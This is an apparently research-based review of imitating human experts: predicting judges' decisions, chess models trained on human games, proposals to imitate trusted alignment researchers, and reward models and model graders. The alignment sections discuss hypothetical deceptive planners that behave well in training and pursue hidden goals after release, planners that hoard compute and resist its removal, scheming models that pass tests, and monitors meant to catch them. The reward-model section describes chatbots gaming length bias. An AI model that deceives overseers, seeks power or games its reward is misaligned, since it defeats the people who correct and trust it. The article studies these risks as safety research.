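*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a record of how a judge reasons helps a language model predict that judge's decision in another case. The researchers chose 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. They had ten models predict how the justice who wrote each opinion had answered the case's central yes-or-no question.

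The models received the facts, the question and an unnamed profile of the justice. The profile placed the justice on 14 scales, such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose. Each model had inferred these positions from the justice's earlier opinions.

Without a profile, a model has to give the same answer for both justices, and since the two disagreed, it is right exactly half the time. With profiles, the models were right 61.7% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%. Unlike the CFO twins, these models had no earlier answers to the same question, so the gain is some evidence that a model can apply what it learned about an expert's reasoning to a different case.

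Profiles improved accuracy only for dissenting justices. Without profiles, the models gave the Court's actual ruling 91% of the time, probably because they had memorized it, so they matched the dissenting justice only 9% of the time. Profiles raised that to 41%, which means that on average the models still gave the majority's answer more often than the dissenter's. Accuracy for justices who wrote majority opinions fell from 91% to 83%.

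One of the 14 scales measured political ideology. When the researchers removed it, the other 13 still raised accuracy by 10 points, so that scale alone doesn't explain the result. But some of the remaining scales, such as the one for attitudes to government power, probably also divide justices along political lines. The models may also have recognized some justices from their profiles, and the researchers suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar cases and invented profiles.

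## Models trained on human chess games

A chess player's decisions lead to wins and losses, whereas nobody can say for certain whether a Supreme Court justice voted the right way. Players write down a game as a list of moves, so the record of a strong player's games is a kind of expert text made up almost entirely of decisions. An Elo rating summarizes a player's results in one number. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

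Most of the research uses games from Lichess, a free chess website with its own version of these ratings. In 2020, the average rating there was 1525, and about 10% of players were above 2000.

### Predicting the next move

McIlroy-Young et al. (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks called Maia. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band. The lowest band started at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Given a position, each network predicted the player's move without searching through possible moves and replies. The test left out the first moves of each game, which people often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

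The networks' best match rates ranged from 50.8% to 52.9%, and each network did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. However, the networks for the lowest and highest bands chose the same move in 65% of positions, which means that much of what they learned was common to all the players.

Later models match more human moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a single network that receives both players' ratings and the last few positions. It matched 57.1% of moves in a test where the original Maia networks matched 51.6%. No model could match every move, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

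Maia imitates groups of players, and imitating one player takes much more data. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reviews earlier work in which fine-tuning Maia on one person's games raised the rate at which it matched their moves by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the general model often did better. A newer method needs only about 20 games because it starts from similar players. Other models identify players from their games with high accuracy. A player can therefore be recognizable even though others of similar strength would also choose most of their moves.

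### Matching moves and matching strength

A chess program can play at a person's level without choosing the same moves. Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human, plays at an amateur level when it is limited to looking a few moves ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such versions and found that they matched human moves only 33% to 41% of the time. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including much weaker players.

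A model can also match most of a person's moves and still play much worse. Suppose that in each game it copies a player for 39 moves, then leaves its queen undefended on the 40th. Its match rate is 97.5%, but it will lose most of its games. A single move can decide a game, but the match rate counts every move equally, just as the imitation loss counts every token equally.

Maia networks can be stronger or weaker than the players they were trained to imitate. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the weakest networks seemed to outplay the people they imitated. The network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 was hundreds of rating points weaker than those players, except in the fastest games, where people have little time to think ahead.

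### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Suppose three players each face the same position many times and find the best move 60% of the time. When they miss it, Ana always plays a move that loses a pawn, Ben one that loses a knight, and Carla one that allows checkmate. A model trained on equal numbers of their games learns to give the best move a probability of 60% and each of the three mistakes 13.3%. It plays the best move 60% of the time, as the players do, if it draws moves according to those probabilities, but every time if it always picks the most probable move.

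Real mistakes are often habits, and habitual mistakes cancel less completely. Suppose each of the three players always handles a given position the same way and gets 60% of positions right, independently of the others, and that no two players make the same mistake. All three are right in 21.6% of positions and exactly two in 43.2%, and in all of these the most probable move is the best one. Only one player is right in another 28.8%. There the model picks among three equally common moves and is right a third of the time, which adds 9.6%. Altogether it finds the best move in 21.6 + 43.2 + 9.6 = 74.4% of positions.

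If the players have the same blind spots, they all choose correctly in the same 60% of positions, and the model does no better than they do. It can even do worse. In a position where each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes the same tempting but wrong capture, the model plays the capture every time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether mistakes cancel in real games. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on Lichess games, capping player ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the written moves, without a board or the rules. The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable moves. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable move.

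At a temperature near zero, the networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 can expect to score about 95% against one rated 1000. The networks' ratings came from games against Stockfish, and they might have done somewhat better or worse against people.

The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that models are generally less accurate at predicting worse moves, which suggests that players agree more on good moves than on bad ones.

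Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that the lower temperature is necessary for a model to outperform its best teacher in their theoretical setting, where every teacher is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. A perfect imitator that draws moves from its learned probabilities gets the average of its teachers' results, which can't be higher than the best teacher's.

The network trained on players up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because its training games were less diverse, and they found that moves in common positions varied less in that data. But the other two networks also reached only about 1500, so that may be the limit for a network of this kind that doesn't look ahead.

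Their theory also covers a model trained on a single teacher. If a referee would reject a flawed paper seven times out of ten, a model that always gives its most probable verdict would reject it every time. The model would be more competent than the referee but a less faithful copy. It would still repeat any mistake the referee makes consistently. The researchers stress that canceling errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions its teachers couldn't.

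In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to written facts. They invented a set of facts and had simulated experts write about them, with each expert making a random error wherever they didn't know a fact. A small language model trained on the writing of 100 experts, who each got only 20% of the facts right, answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

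Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions, which would spoil this result. They describe two other ways a model can outperform its teachers. If experts write mostly about what they know, the most common answer on each subject comes from people who understand it. A model can also combine facts that no single expert has in full. For example, it can learn where someone works from one writer and where that employer is based from another. Both depend on having several experts with different knowledge, so they offer little to someone imitating a single expert.

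### Why strong players are harder to copy

Suppose a capture looks natural but loses to a reply three moves later. A strong player works this out and makes a quiet move instead. The game record contains only the quiet move, much as a published proof omits the failed attempts. A network that learns from the record has to recognize from the position alone that the capture fails, using the same amount of computation as it would for an obvious move.

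A network can do some of this work internally. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that Maia-3 relies on later stages of its computation when set to imitate stronger players, and compares this with how people plan further ahead as they improve. But the number of stages is fixed, so the network can't spend longer thinking about a move as a person can.

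Developers can add a search to Maia, so that it tries out moves and replies before choosing. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that this lowered the rate at which Maia matched people's moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues showed that the problem was how the first team had set up the search. Their own search used Maia's estimates of who was winning, but stayed close to the moves that Maia predicted a person would play.

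The table shows how often the models matched human moves. The last column gives the setting with the weakest pull toward human moves. The model for Go, another board game, learned from professional games.

| Players predicted | No search | Best search setting | Weakest pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
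| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gain in chess was largest for the strongest players, as we would expect if they calculate more. Search also made the models much stronger. With some settings, a model won more than 90% of its games against the same model without search and predicted people's moves better. The researchers did not test these models against people.

For games in which players move simultaneously, Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL, which chooses the move probabilities that maximize

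expected value − λ × KL(program ‖ human model)

Here λ sets how much the divergence from the human model matters. For a single decision with known values, the solution is to multiply the human model's probability for each move by e^(value/λ), then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the human model gives a capture a 70% probability and a quiet move 30%, but the search estimates their chances of winning at 40% and 60%. With λ = 1, the program plays the quiet move 34% of the time. With λ = 0.1, this rises to 76%, and with λ = 0.01 it is almost 100%. Lowering λ therefore makes the program a stronger player but a less faithful copy.

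The researchers tested piKL on a version without messaging of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted people's moves about as well as pure imitation did, and it scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitation model.

### Search against human opponents

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million human games to predict people's moves, how long they would think and who would win. They tested Allie against real players and let it search, either by the same amount on every move or for longer when it predicted a person would think longer. Both versions searched the same amount on average.

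Allie and Maia played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The last two columns of the table give each system's performance rating against players at two levels.

| System | Moves matched | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 55.7% | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, equal search on every move | 55.9% | 1180 | 2318 |
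| Allie, search based on human thinking time | 55.9% | 1196 | 2528 |

Against the strongest players, search based on human thinking time raised Allie's performance rating by 392 points, but its overall match rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at match rates would have missed nearly all of the improvement. The ratings are approximate because, if the games were split evenly, each system would have played fewer than 200 against each rating group.

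Without search, Allie picked moves at random, weighted by its learned probabilities, so occasional unlikely blunders could explain some of its weakness. But a version set to imitate players rated 2500 and always play its most probable move still performed at only 2260 against them. This change removed some mistakes but didn't make up for the lack of calculation.

Allie learned to judge positions only from human games, without a chess engine, so search added no outside expertise. Search let the model apply what it had learned to positions that might arise later, which suggests that it had learned more judgment through imitation than its moves without search showed.

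Carlson's Matilda, from 2026, uses search to predict human moves rather than to find winning ones. Maia-3 generates 16 candidate moves, the chess engine Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network learns how much those evaluations should change the prediction. For players rated above 3000 in blitz, a fast form of chess, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%.

Maia-3 is unreliable for such strong players, so extra training on their games might have explained the gain. Carlson checked this by training two otherwise identical networks, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. For players rated above 3000, the evaluations lowered the prediction loss by 9.6%, while the network without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided.

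Matilda improved little on Maia-3 for blitz players rated between 2500 and 2800, but this doesn't show that those players calculate less, because Carlson did not give Matilda Stockfish's evaluations for their games. In Go, which provides a better comparison, search improved predictions of professionals' moves but made almost no difference for strong amateurs. Search helped about as much with professional games from 2014 and 2015 as with games from 2025, so memorization of modern engines' moves doesn't fully explain the result.

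A model can also write out its search as text, as reasoning models do with mathematics. According to *CHSM8* (2026), a 2025 model called MAV reached grandmaster level this way, without a separate search program.

### Learning from an engine's evaluations

A network can play chess very well without searching if it is trained on the results of another program's search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15 billion evaluations, which would have taken one computer about 24 years. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these evaluations and had it play the move it rated highest.

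The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Because it sometimes failed to make progress in winning positions, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among its top moves when all of them were winning easily. Against other programs, the network was rated 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training evaluations. That gap implies an expected score of about 8% for the network in games against that version.

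DeepMind's network differs from Maia in both its teacher and its training data. Stockfish is much stronger than any person, and its evaluations also show how good the rejected moves were. To separate these effects, Ruoss and colleagues trained smaller networks either on the evaluations or only on Stockfish's best move in each position. The network trained on evaluations solved 83.3% of the chess puzzles it was tested on, and the one trained on best moves solved 65.7%. Most of this gap seems to come from the amount of data, since each position supplies about 29 evaluations but only one best move. The gap largely disappeared when both methods used the same number of examples.

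Monroe and colleagues have since built a stronger network that plays without search, trained on games that another engine, Leela Chess Zero, played against itself. For each position, the training data recorded how much of its search the engine had spent on each move, so the network learned which alternatives the engine had searched heavily. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2374 to the DeepMind network's 2299, and it used less than 2% as much computation per move. Human experts' records rarely contain anything similar; a referee's report, for example, gives the verdict but not how close the referee came to a different one.

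## Proposals to imitate trusted alignment researchers

Some researchers have proposed training a model to imitate people they trust to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They would then run many copies of the model, or run it faster than a person can think. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 years of one person's work in a year. The researchers propose imitation because people can't yet check whether an alignment method would work on systems far more capable than people, so they can't score a model's research during training the way a chess engine scores moves. The plan makes sense only if the copies are as trustworthy as the person and also do good research.

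### Forms of the proposal

Michael Cohen suggested a simple version in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). Researchers would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them text, images and video, and record what they type in response. They would train a model to predict the keystrokes, then stop updating it. Cohen asked whether enough fast copies of such a model could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. The copies could organize themselves as people do, with some managing the others.

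Paul Christiano's schemes imitate a team. A person, H, answers a question with the help of several copies of a simple assistant, A₀, each of which handles part of it. Christiano calls this step amplification. In the next step, distillation, developers train a new assistant to give the team's answer directly. The new assistant then replaces the old one, and the process repeats:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

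Each round should produce an assistant that can do alone what previously took a person and a group of helpers.

Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) starts from a thought experiment about uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running it as software. Wyeth expects that a typical person's upload would care at least a little about the original. Since nobody can make such a scan, a program would have to learn to imitate the person gradually, from their behavior and recordings of their brain activity. The result would be aligned with that one person. Wyeth doesn't believe there is a single set of "human values" to aim for.

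All these schemes need records of people at work, and published papers leave out most of their authors' reasoning. One plan is for alignment researchers to save the edit histories of their drafts and code, along with messages, meetings, screen recordings and keystrokes. A model could then be trained to predict the author's next insertion or deletion in a half-finished document, which would teach it how the author revises an idea. Researchers could also talk through their work aloud. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, recorded himself doing this on a small research problem and estimated that narrating adds 10% to 20% to the time a task takes.

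Recordings like these would preserve the order in which ideas came. The competition solvers who wrote up their thinking afterwards often lost that order. But the recordings would be intrusive, and a leak could expose private conversations or sensitive research. The amount of text is another limit. A researcher who produced 3,000 tokens of drafts and commentary on each of 250 working days a year would need four years to match the three million tokens used to imitate Dennett.

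### The safety case

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced model trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument has four premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
3. A model that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
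4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

The first premise is true, but nobody has ever had the opportunities that a thousand fast copies might have. The second premise partly addresses this, but "very few" allows for exceptions, so it matters whom the model imitates.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. A model can match a person on almost every decision and still differ on a crucial one, as a chess program can copy 39 moves and lose its queen on the 40th. But a single random error is unlikely to cause extinction, because taking control of humanity would require a long series of actions that no person would take. The danger would have to come from a systematic difference between the model and the person.

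Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent rewarded for results may understand what people want and still do something else that earns more reward. An imitator is trained to do what a person would do, so understanding people better should make it safer.

The conclusion is narrow. A model could satisfy it and still lie, sabotage a rival's work or give bad advice, since people do all of these things.

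### A planner inside the imitator

People plan, so a model that imitates their decisions well probably also has to do something like planning. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argued that training is unlikely to recover a person's way of planning exactly, and that a slightly wrong version could be dangerous. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, or stop caring about further gains past some point, and the model might learn to plan without those limits.

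A researcher who needs more computing power for an experiment that ends on Friday might ask a colleague for it. A planner with no deadline, and no amount that would be enough, would have a reason to keep acquiring computing power and to stop anyone from taking it away. Krueger was quite unsure how much this matters. He noted that mistakes in imitation might be harmless, and that developers could choose types of model that are less likely to plan.

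In the replies to *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger worried that unlimited planning is probably simpler to describe than human planning, with its shortcuts and restrictions, and that learning methods tend to prefer simple explanations. Cohen replied that the data would quickly rule out the unlimited planner, because the people in the recordings never try to take over the world.

This could happen quickly. Suppose the unlimited planner starts out 1,000 times as probable as the human-like one because it is simpler, but the human-like planner is twice as likely to make each recorded decision. After 10 decisions, the two are about equally probable. After 30, the human-like planner is about a million times as probable as the unlimited one.

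Krueger called this a very good argument but pointed out that neural networks don't keep a list of explanations and weigh them. They often learn a general idea first and its exceptions later, so a network might learn to plan before it learns how people limit their plans. Cohen and Hutter answer that if a better explanation is close by, training will find it. Also, the period before the network learns those limits would matter only if developers let the model act during it or stopped training too soon.

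The calculation depends on the two planners behaving differently in the recorded situations. If they would make the same decisions in all of them, no amount of data can distinguish them. Cohen and Hutter reply that no person has ever planned optimally in any situation, so the two planners would differ in every one. This is convincing for a planner with no limits, but less so for one that plans like the researcher in familiar situations and plans without limits only in situations the researcher never faced.

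A planner inside a model might also hide its aims. In a scenario that Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, the planner realizes it is in training. It behaves as the developers want so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goal after release. Their examples involve reinforcement learning, but Cohen and Hutter consider what the scenario would require in an imitator and give two replies.

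First, the planner would have to believe that its choices affect the world after training. Training gives an imitator no experience of this, because its choices have only ever changed a prediction. It may know a lot about the world and still have no reason to think of its outputs as actions in it.

Second, Cohen and Hutter argue that the planner would be useless during training, because another part of the network would have to work out what a person would do and the planner would only approve the answer. Training should therefore replace the planner with something that always approves, or use the planner's part of the network to improve the predictions. They concede that this reply depends on how the network is built, especially on whether the planner and the imitator share parameters.

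Wyeth, who draws on their paper, is less confident and suspects that large neural networks trained to imitate people are not safe by default. Wyeth claims only that some safe method of imitation should exist.

### How exact the imitation has to be

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of many alignment proposals, saw an advantage in exact imitation. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he gives the example of training an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can easily check that the program solves the cube, but not whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send cellphone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would avoid this problem, because its programs would contain hidden features only if the programmer's would.

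Yudkowsky worries about how quickly this protection disappears when the imitation is inexact. That depends on how the model differs from the person. A model that behaved exactly like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent would probably be just as safe. If its outputs were only numerically close to Christiano's, the small differences could be harmful. A model that people merely couldn't tell from a human might still do any harm that people can't detect.

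Small differences between a model and the researcher it imitates matter more when many copies of the model are running. Suppose the model departs from what the researcher would do once in 10,000 decisions. A thousand copies making 100 decisions a day each would then make ten such departures a day. Other copies could catch many of these if they were random slips, but copies of the same model will tend to go wrong in the same places, so a second copy is a poor check on the first.

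In the replies to *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen argued that moderate errors about a person's values are not especially dangerous. An imitation would have to be extremely inaccurate to care nothing for human life, and one that was only slightly off would have little reason to rebel if its tasks were reasonable and its working conditions good.

Yudkowsky also thinks imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program that beats a Go master is easier to build than one whose games a scholar would mistake for the master's. In replies included in the same document, Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the Rubik's Cube problem, but he didn't think it was plausible and said his approach doesn't rely on it. He hoped that a more capable overseer with access to the model's internal workings could detect harmful side effects, and that developers could find the situations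 in which a model is most likely to behave badly.

Wyeth discusses Yudkowsky's related argument that an actress who can predict what you will do must be smarter than you are. One simulation of a referee produces one verdict, but training requires the model to estimate the probability of each verdict. If the referee rejects a kind of paper 70% of the time, a program that estimated this from 100 simulations would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. A model that has to predict well may therefore need abilities that the person lacks, which could include planning of its own.

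Wyeth accepts the argument but proposes to make the person easier to predict. If a person's next action were certain, simulating them once would be enough. Wyeth would therefore give the model recordings of the person's brain activity, using older and older recordings as training goes on so that the model can't just detect a choice the person has already made. Wyeth would also train the model from scratch, because a model with far more knowledge than the person could be dangerous if the imitation failed. None of the earlier experiments used brain data, so there is little evidence about how much it would help.

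### People in extreme situations

Wei Dai raised a different problem in the replies to Cohen. People themselves may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and even a faithful imitation would share this weakness.

Running a model of a researcher very fast would put it in circumstances the researcher never faced. At 10,000 times normal speed, an hour's wait for an answer would be like a wait of more than a year. Wyeth acknowledges that running an upload this much faster than everything around it could drive it insane, and that someone could torture an upload into turning on its original. No recording shows how a researcher would behave after centuries of work or with power over everyone else, so the model would have to extrapolate.

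Wyeth's answer is to copy more than ten people, choose the first ones carefully and let the others restrain anyone who turns out to be dangerous. Dai still objects that power might corrupt the copies and that a group chosen for skill in philosophy wouldn't represent humanity's views. Dai would prefer to pause AI development for at least several decades, until people understand how to solve philosophical problems reliably, and then build an AI assistant that is exceptionally good at philosophy to help with alignment. Dai considers uploading carefully chosen people somewhat acceptable, but a lot scarier.

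Cohen's proposal avoids some of this because the model has to imitate people only in the situations it will face, so developers could give it tasks much like those in the recordings. This approach is reasonable for checking a proof or criticizing a draft. It fits badly with Cohen's larger goal of preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI, since no one has ever done a job like that.

### An imitator that can't keep learning

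A researcher who spends six months on a hard problem usually ends up with new ideas. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. A frozen imitator can take in new information through its prompt, but its parameters stay the same.

In March 2026, Steven Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that this limit is very hard to overcome by imitation. Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on a complete record of another program learning an Atari game over a million steps. With its parameters then frozen, the transformer would have to reproduce what the other program achieved by changing its own parameters a million times. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice. On this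 view, a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of learning an established subject, but it can't imitate learning well enough to spend years building a new field.

In another thought experiment, Byrnes imagines training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks, because the concepts build on one another and the network can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces each token. Writing notes wouldn't help, in his view, because the model would understand its notes no better than the textbooks.

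A commenter disagreed about the notes, arguing that a long series of them allows many more steps in sequence because each token the model writes becomes input for the next round of computation. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations it can easily use. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The same commenter suggested that automating AI research might not require a model to learn so deeply, because the field already has most of the concepts it needs. Whether that holds for alignment depends on whether the missing solutions combine known ideas or need new ones.

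Developers could add a mechanism that changes the model's parameters as it works, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that such a mechanism may be closer than people commonly assume. But a critic responding to Wyeth pointed out that this would weaken the safety case. Cohen and Hutter's argument covers what a model learns by imitating people, not what it learns afterwards from rewards. For example, a model that imitates a researcher who always reports failed experiments may stop reporting them if it then learns from a reward for high test scores.

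Wyeth wants to avoid this by having the model imitate how the person learns as well as what they do. This would require a theory of how a network can learn to imitate someone who is also learning. Wyeth is trying to develop one but reports little progress so far. Recording the same researchers for years would at least provide examples of people learning, but a few dozen researchers would provide only a few dozen examples.

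### What safety and usefulness each require

As Cohen and Hutter define the problem, a model may be safe as long as it does nothing the person it imitates wouldn't do. It doesn't have to be good at research. A model that learned a researcher's caution and vocabulary but none of their insight could meet this standard, and so could one that answered every hard question with "I don't know".

Useful research requires judgment on questions nobody has answered, so there is no recorded verdict to copy. Evidence from other fields gives little reason to think imitation alone can supply that judgment. Survey twins did poorly on new questions unless their records contained something closely related. Mendes and colleagues' model, trained on expert mathematics, solved more problems when given 128 attempts at each, but no more when given only one.

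More copies of a researcher, like more attempts by a single model, help only if someone can recognize a good result. A computer program may be able to pick out a correct mathematical proof, but to pick out a good plan for aligning a very capable AI, people would need the judgment they hoped the copies would supply.

Dividing the work among copies raises a similar problem. As Yudkowsky understood it, Christiano's plan used simulated people who each work for a day, because month-long recordings would yield too few training examples. Yudkowsky doubted that workers who could learn only basic algebra in a day could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they managed it by following steps none of them understood, their good intentions wouldn't guarantee a good result. Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be divided into small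 pieces, and suggested testing this on simpler tasks.

Poor judgment could also undermine safety indirectly. Suppose a model imitating a respected researcher writes a flawed plan in that researcher's usual careful style. The model has done nothing the researcher would refuse to do, but people may trust the plan because they trust the researcher. If they then use the plan to build a more powerful system, that system could cause much more harm than the model would cause directly.

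### Current practice and when to defer

Developers train the frontier models that do research in 2026 on human text and then use reinforcement learning to reward successful results, so these models are not pure imitators. Wyeth expects pure imitation to produce less capable systems for the same computing power, with a gap that probably grows as computing power increases. A participant in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* argued that this is partly because an imitator has to learn a person's irrelevant quirks, while an agent trained on rewards can ignore whatever doesn't affect the outcome. Cohen replied that an AI capable of taking over the world would also need a detailed understanding of how people think, so the difference might be smaller than it seems.

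Imitation still matters in training these models. Dwarkesh Patel, introducing a debate with Ryan Greenblatt about self-improving AI, said that data from human experts underlies most current AI progress. Developers can also use a KL penalty to keep a model close to an imitator while it learns from rewards. But Cohen and Hutter's safety case explicitly excludes agents trained to be as competent as possible over long periods, and they urge regulators to treat such agents differently. Their reply about hidden planners is also weaker for a model that is rewarded for the results of code it runs, because that model has experience of its outputs changing something outside itself.

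Recent writing is about when people should trust AI systems as researchers, however those systems were trained. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt defines deferring as letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing safer and more capable successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt expects deferring to become harder to avoid as AI improves, and thinks that if people plan to defer, it is safest to do so when the systems are only slightly more capable than the minimum required.

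Lee (2026), in *Bruce W. Lee's Shortform*, lists at least four conditions for trusting an AI with essential safety work. The first is that it isn't scheming, that is, hiding its real aims behind good behavior. A scheming model could pass tests of the other conditions, especially if the tests only measure its behavior.

*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* returns to the idea of copying a trusted researcher. It suggests creating a varied population of simulated Yudkowskys that would fail in slightly different ways and use tools such as lie detectors to find and repair one another's faults. The essay leaves open whether this would work. It suggests that monitors might detect a simulation's intention to do six-month tasks safely and then turn against people once it is in charge of building its successor. They would have more trouble with a simulation that sincerely believed a mistaken plan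 was safe, because there would be no deception to detect.

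## Models that stand in for a human overseer

People can't read everything a language model produces, so developers train other models to judge it as a person would. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison between pieces of work. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt a model makes, often many thousands of them. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) planned about 80 hours of physicians' time to write and check 80 cases for *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese version of a medical test. Their model grader then made more than 110,000 judgments, at roughly 7,300 an hour.

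### Reward models as imitated raters

A reward model imitates the people who rate a chatbot's answers. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. This is the imitation loss applied only to verdicts, so a reward model doesn't have to predict any prose.

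A reward model learns whatever influenced the raters' verdicts. Suppose raters value accuracy but also like long answers. Between a right and a wrong answer of the same length, they choose the right one 88% of the time. Between two equally good answers, they choose the one with an extra paragraph 62% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices gives 2 points for being right and 0.5 for the extra paragraph. If it also gives 0.5 for each further paragraph, a wrong answer with five extra paragraphs scores 2.5, while a short right answer scores 2. Even if the raters never compared such a pair, a chatbot trained to get high scores may learn to write long wrong answers, because adding paragraphs is easier than being right.

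*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training chatbots on human preferences greatly amplifies the data's slight preference for longer answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features that can raise a reward model's scores, including exclamation marks and words repeated from the question. In mathematics, a reward model may learn to reward detail instead of correctness, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). Correctness is hard to check, and a rater's choice doesn't show which quality it was based on.

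Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. Independent mistakes can cancel, as they did in the chess models, but a shared bias pushes every total in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a bias that moves a preference from 50% to 53%, which is a lead of 0.12 points in the formula above. More data from the same raters would only make the model's estimate of that lead more precise.

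If raters prefer longer answers, a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores is imitating them faithfully. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that surface cues predict the raters' choices in the training data. Removing the bias can therefore make the imitation less faithful. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made scores depend less on length but also made the models worse at predicting preferences. On requests where raters preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

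Reward models' bias toward long answers is hard to measure because longer answers are sometimes better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) addresses this by using mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be a single number or several hundred words. The researchers count a preference as bias only if a reward model prefers a wrong answer to a right one because the wrong one is wordier.

### How well model graders match experts

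Experts disagree with each other, so a model's agreement with them is hard to interpret without knowing how often they agree among themselves. In HealthBench, the English-language test that Hisada and colleagues adapted, physicians decided whether answers to medical questions met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, although most cases had only two graders. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model grader, GPT-4.1.

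Differences in overall strictness explained very little of the physicians' disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Some of that remainder may reflect a physician's stable view of a particular case, like the person-by-item signal in surveys, but nobody can separate it from noise because no physician graded the same case twice. Missing information in a case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, so clearer cases might produce more agreement.

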